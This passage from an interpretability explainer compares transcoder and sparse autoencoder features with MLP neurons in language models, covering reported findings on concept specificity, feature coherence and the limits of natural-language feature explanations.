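SAEs and transcoders can represent specific concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found a transcoder feature that was strongly active on the phrase in 76% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. In another example, the model had to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in one layer were involved, and each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder combined groups of two to four neurons into features that responded specifically to red.

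Neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features at moderate activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the passages where a neuron is most active were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature, but including passages with weaker activations reduced coherence more for neurons. However, neurons did as well as transcoder features or better on a broad set of classification tasks.

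These tests concern transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski found fewer copies of neurons in MLP-output SAEs than in transcoders, and suggest that these SAEs may be a more promising basis for attribution graphs. Fewer copies could mean that an SAE adds more useful structure, or only that its features are further from the MLP's computation.

Some newer SAEs are trained to find features that affect the model's output. For example, McDougall and colleagues finetuned a few of theirs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This makes the features more relevant to the model's behavior, but doesn't make them unique.

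Even a reliable feature is hard to describe precisely. In *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, researchers at EleutherAI had a language model predict each transcoder feature's activation from its written explanation, then replaced the actual activations with these predictions. This raised the loss about as much as setting the transcoder's output to zero, and an SAE on the residual stream gave similar results. A table of connections between labeled features may therefore suggest what the model does but omit details the model depends on.

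For existing models, the most practical approach is to use features and neurons together. A sparse autoencoder feature can suggest a specific concept to investigate. Before relying on the feature's connections, one can check whether it reappears when the autoencoder is trained with another seed, identify which neurons it combines, and trace the connections through those neurons in the original MLP.
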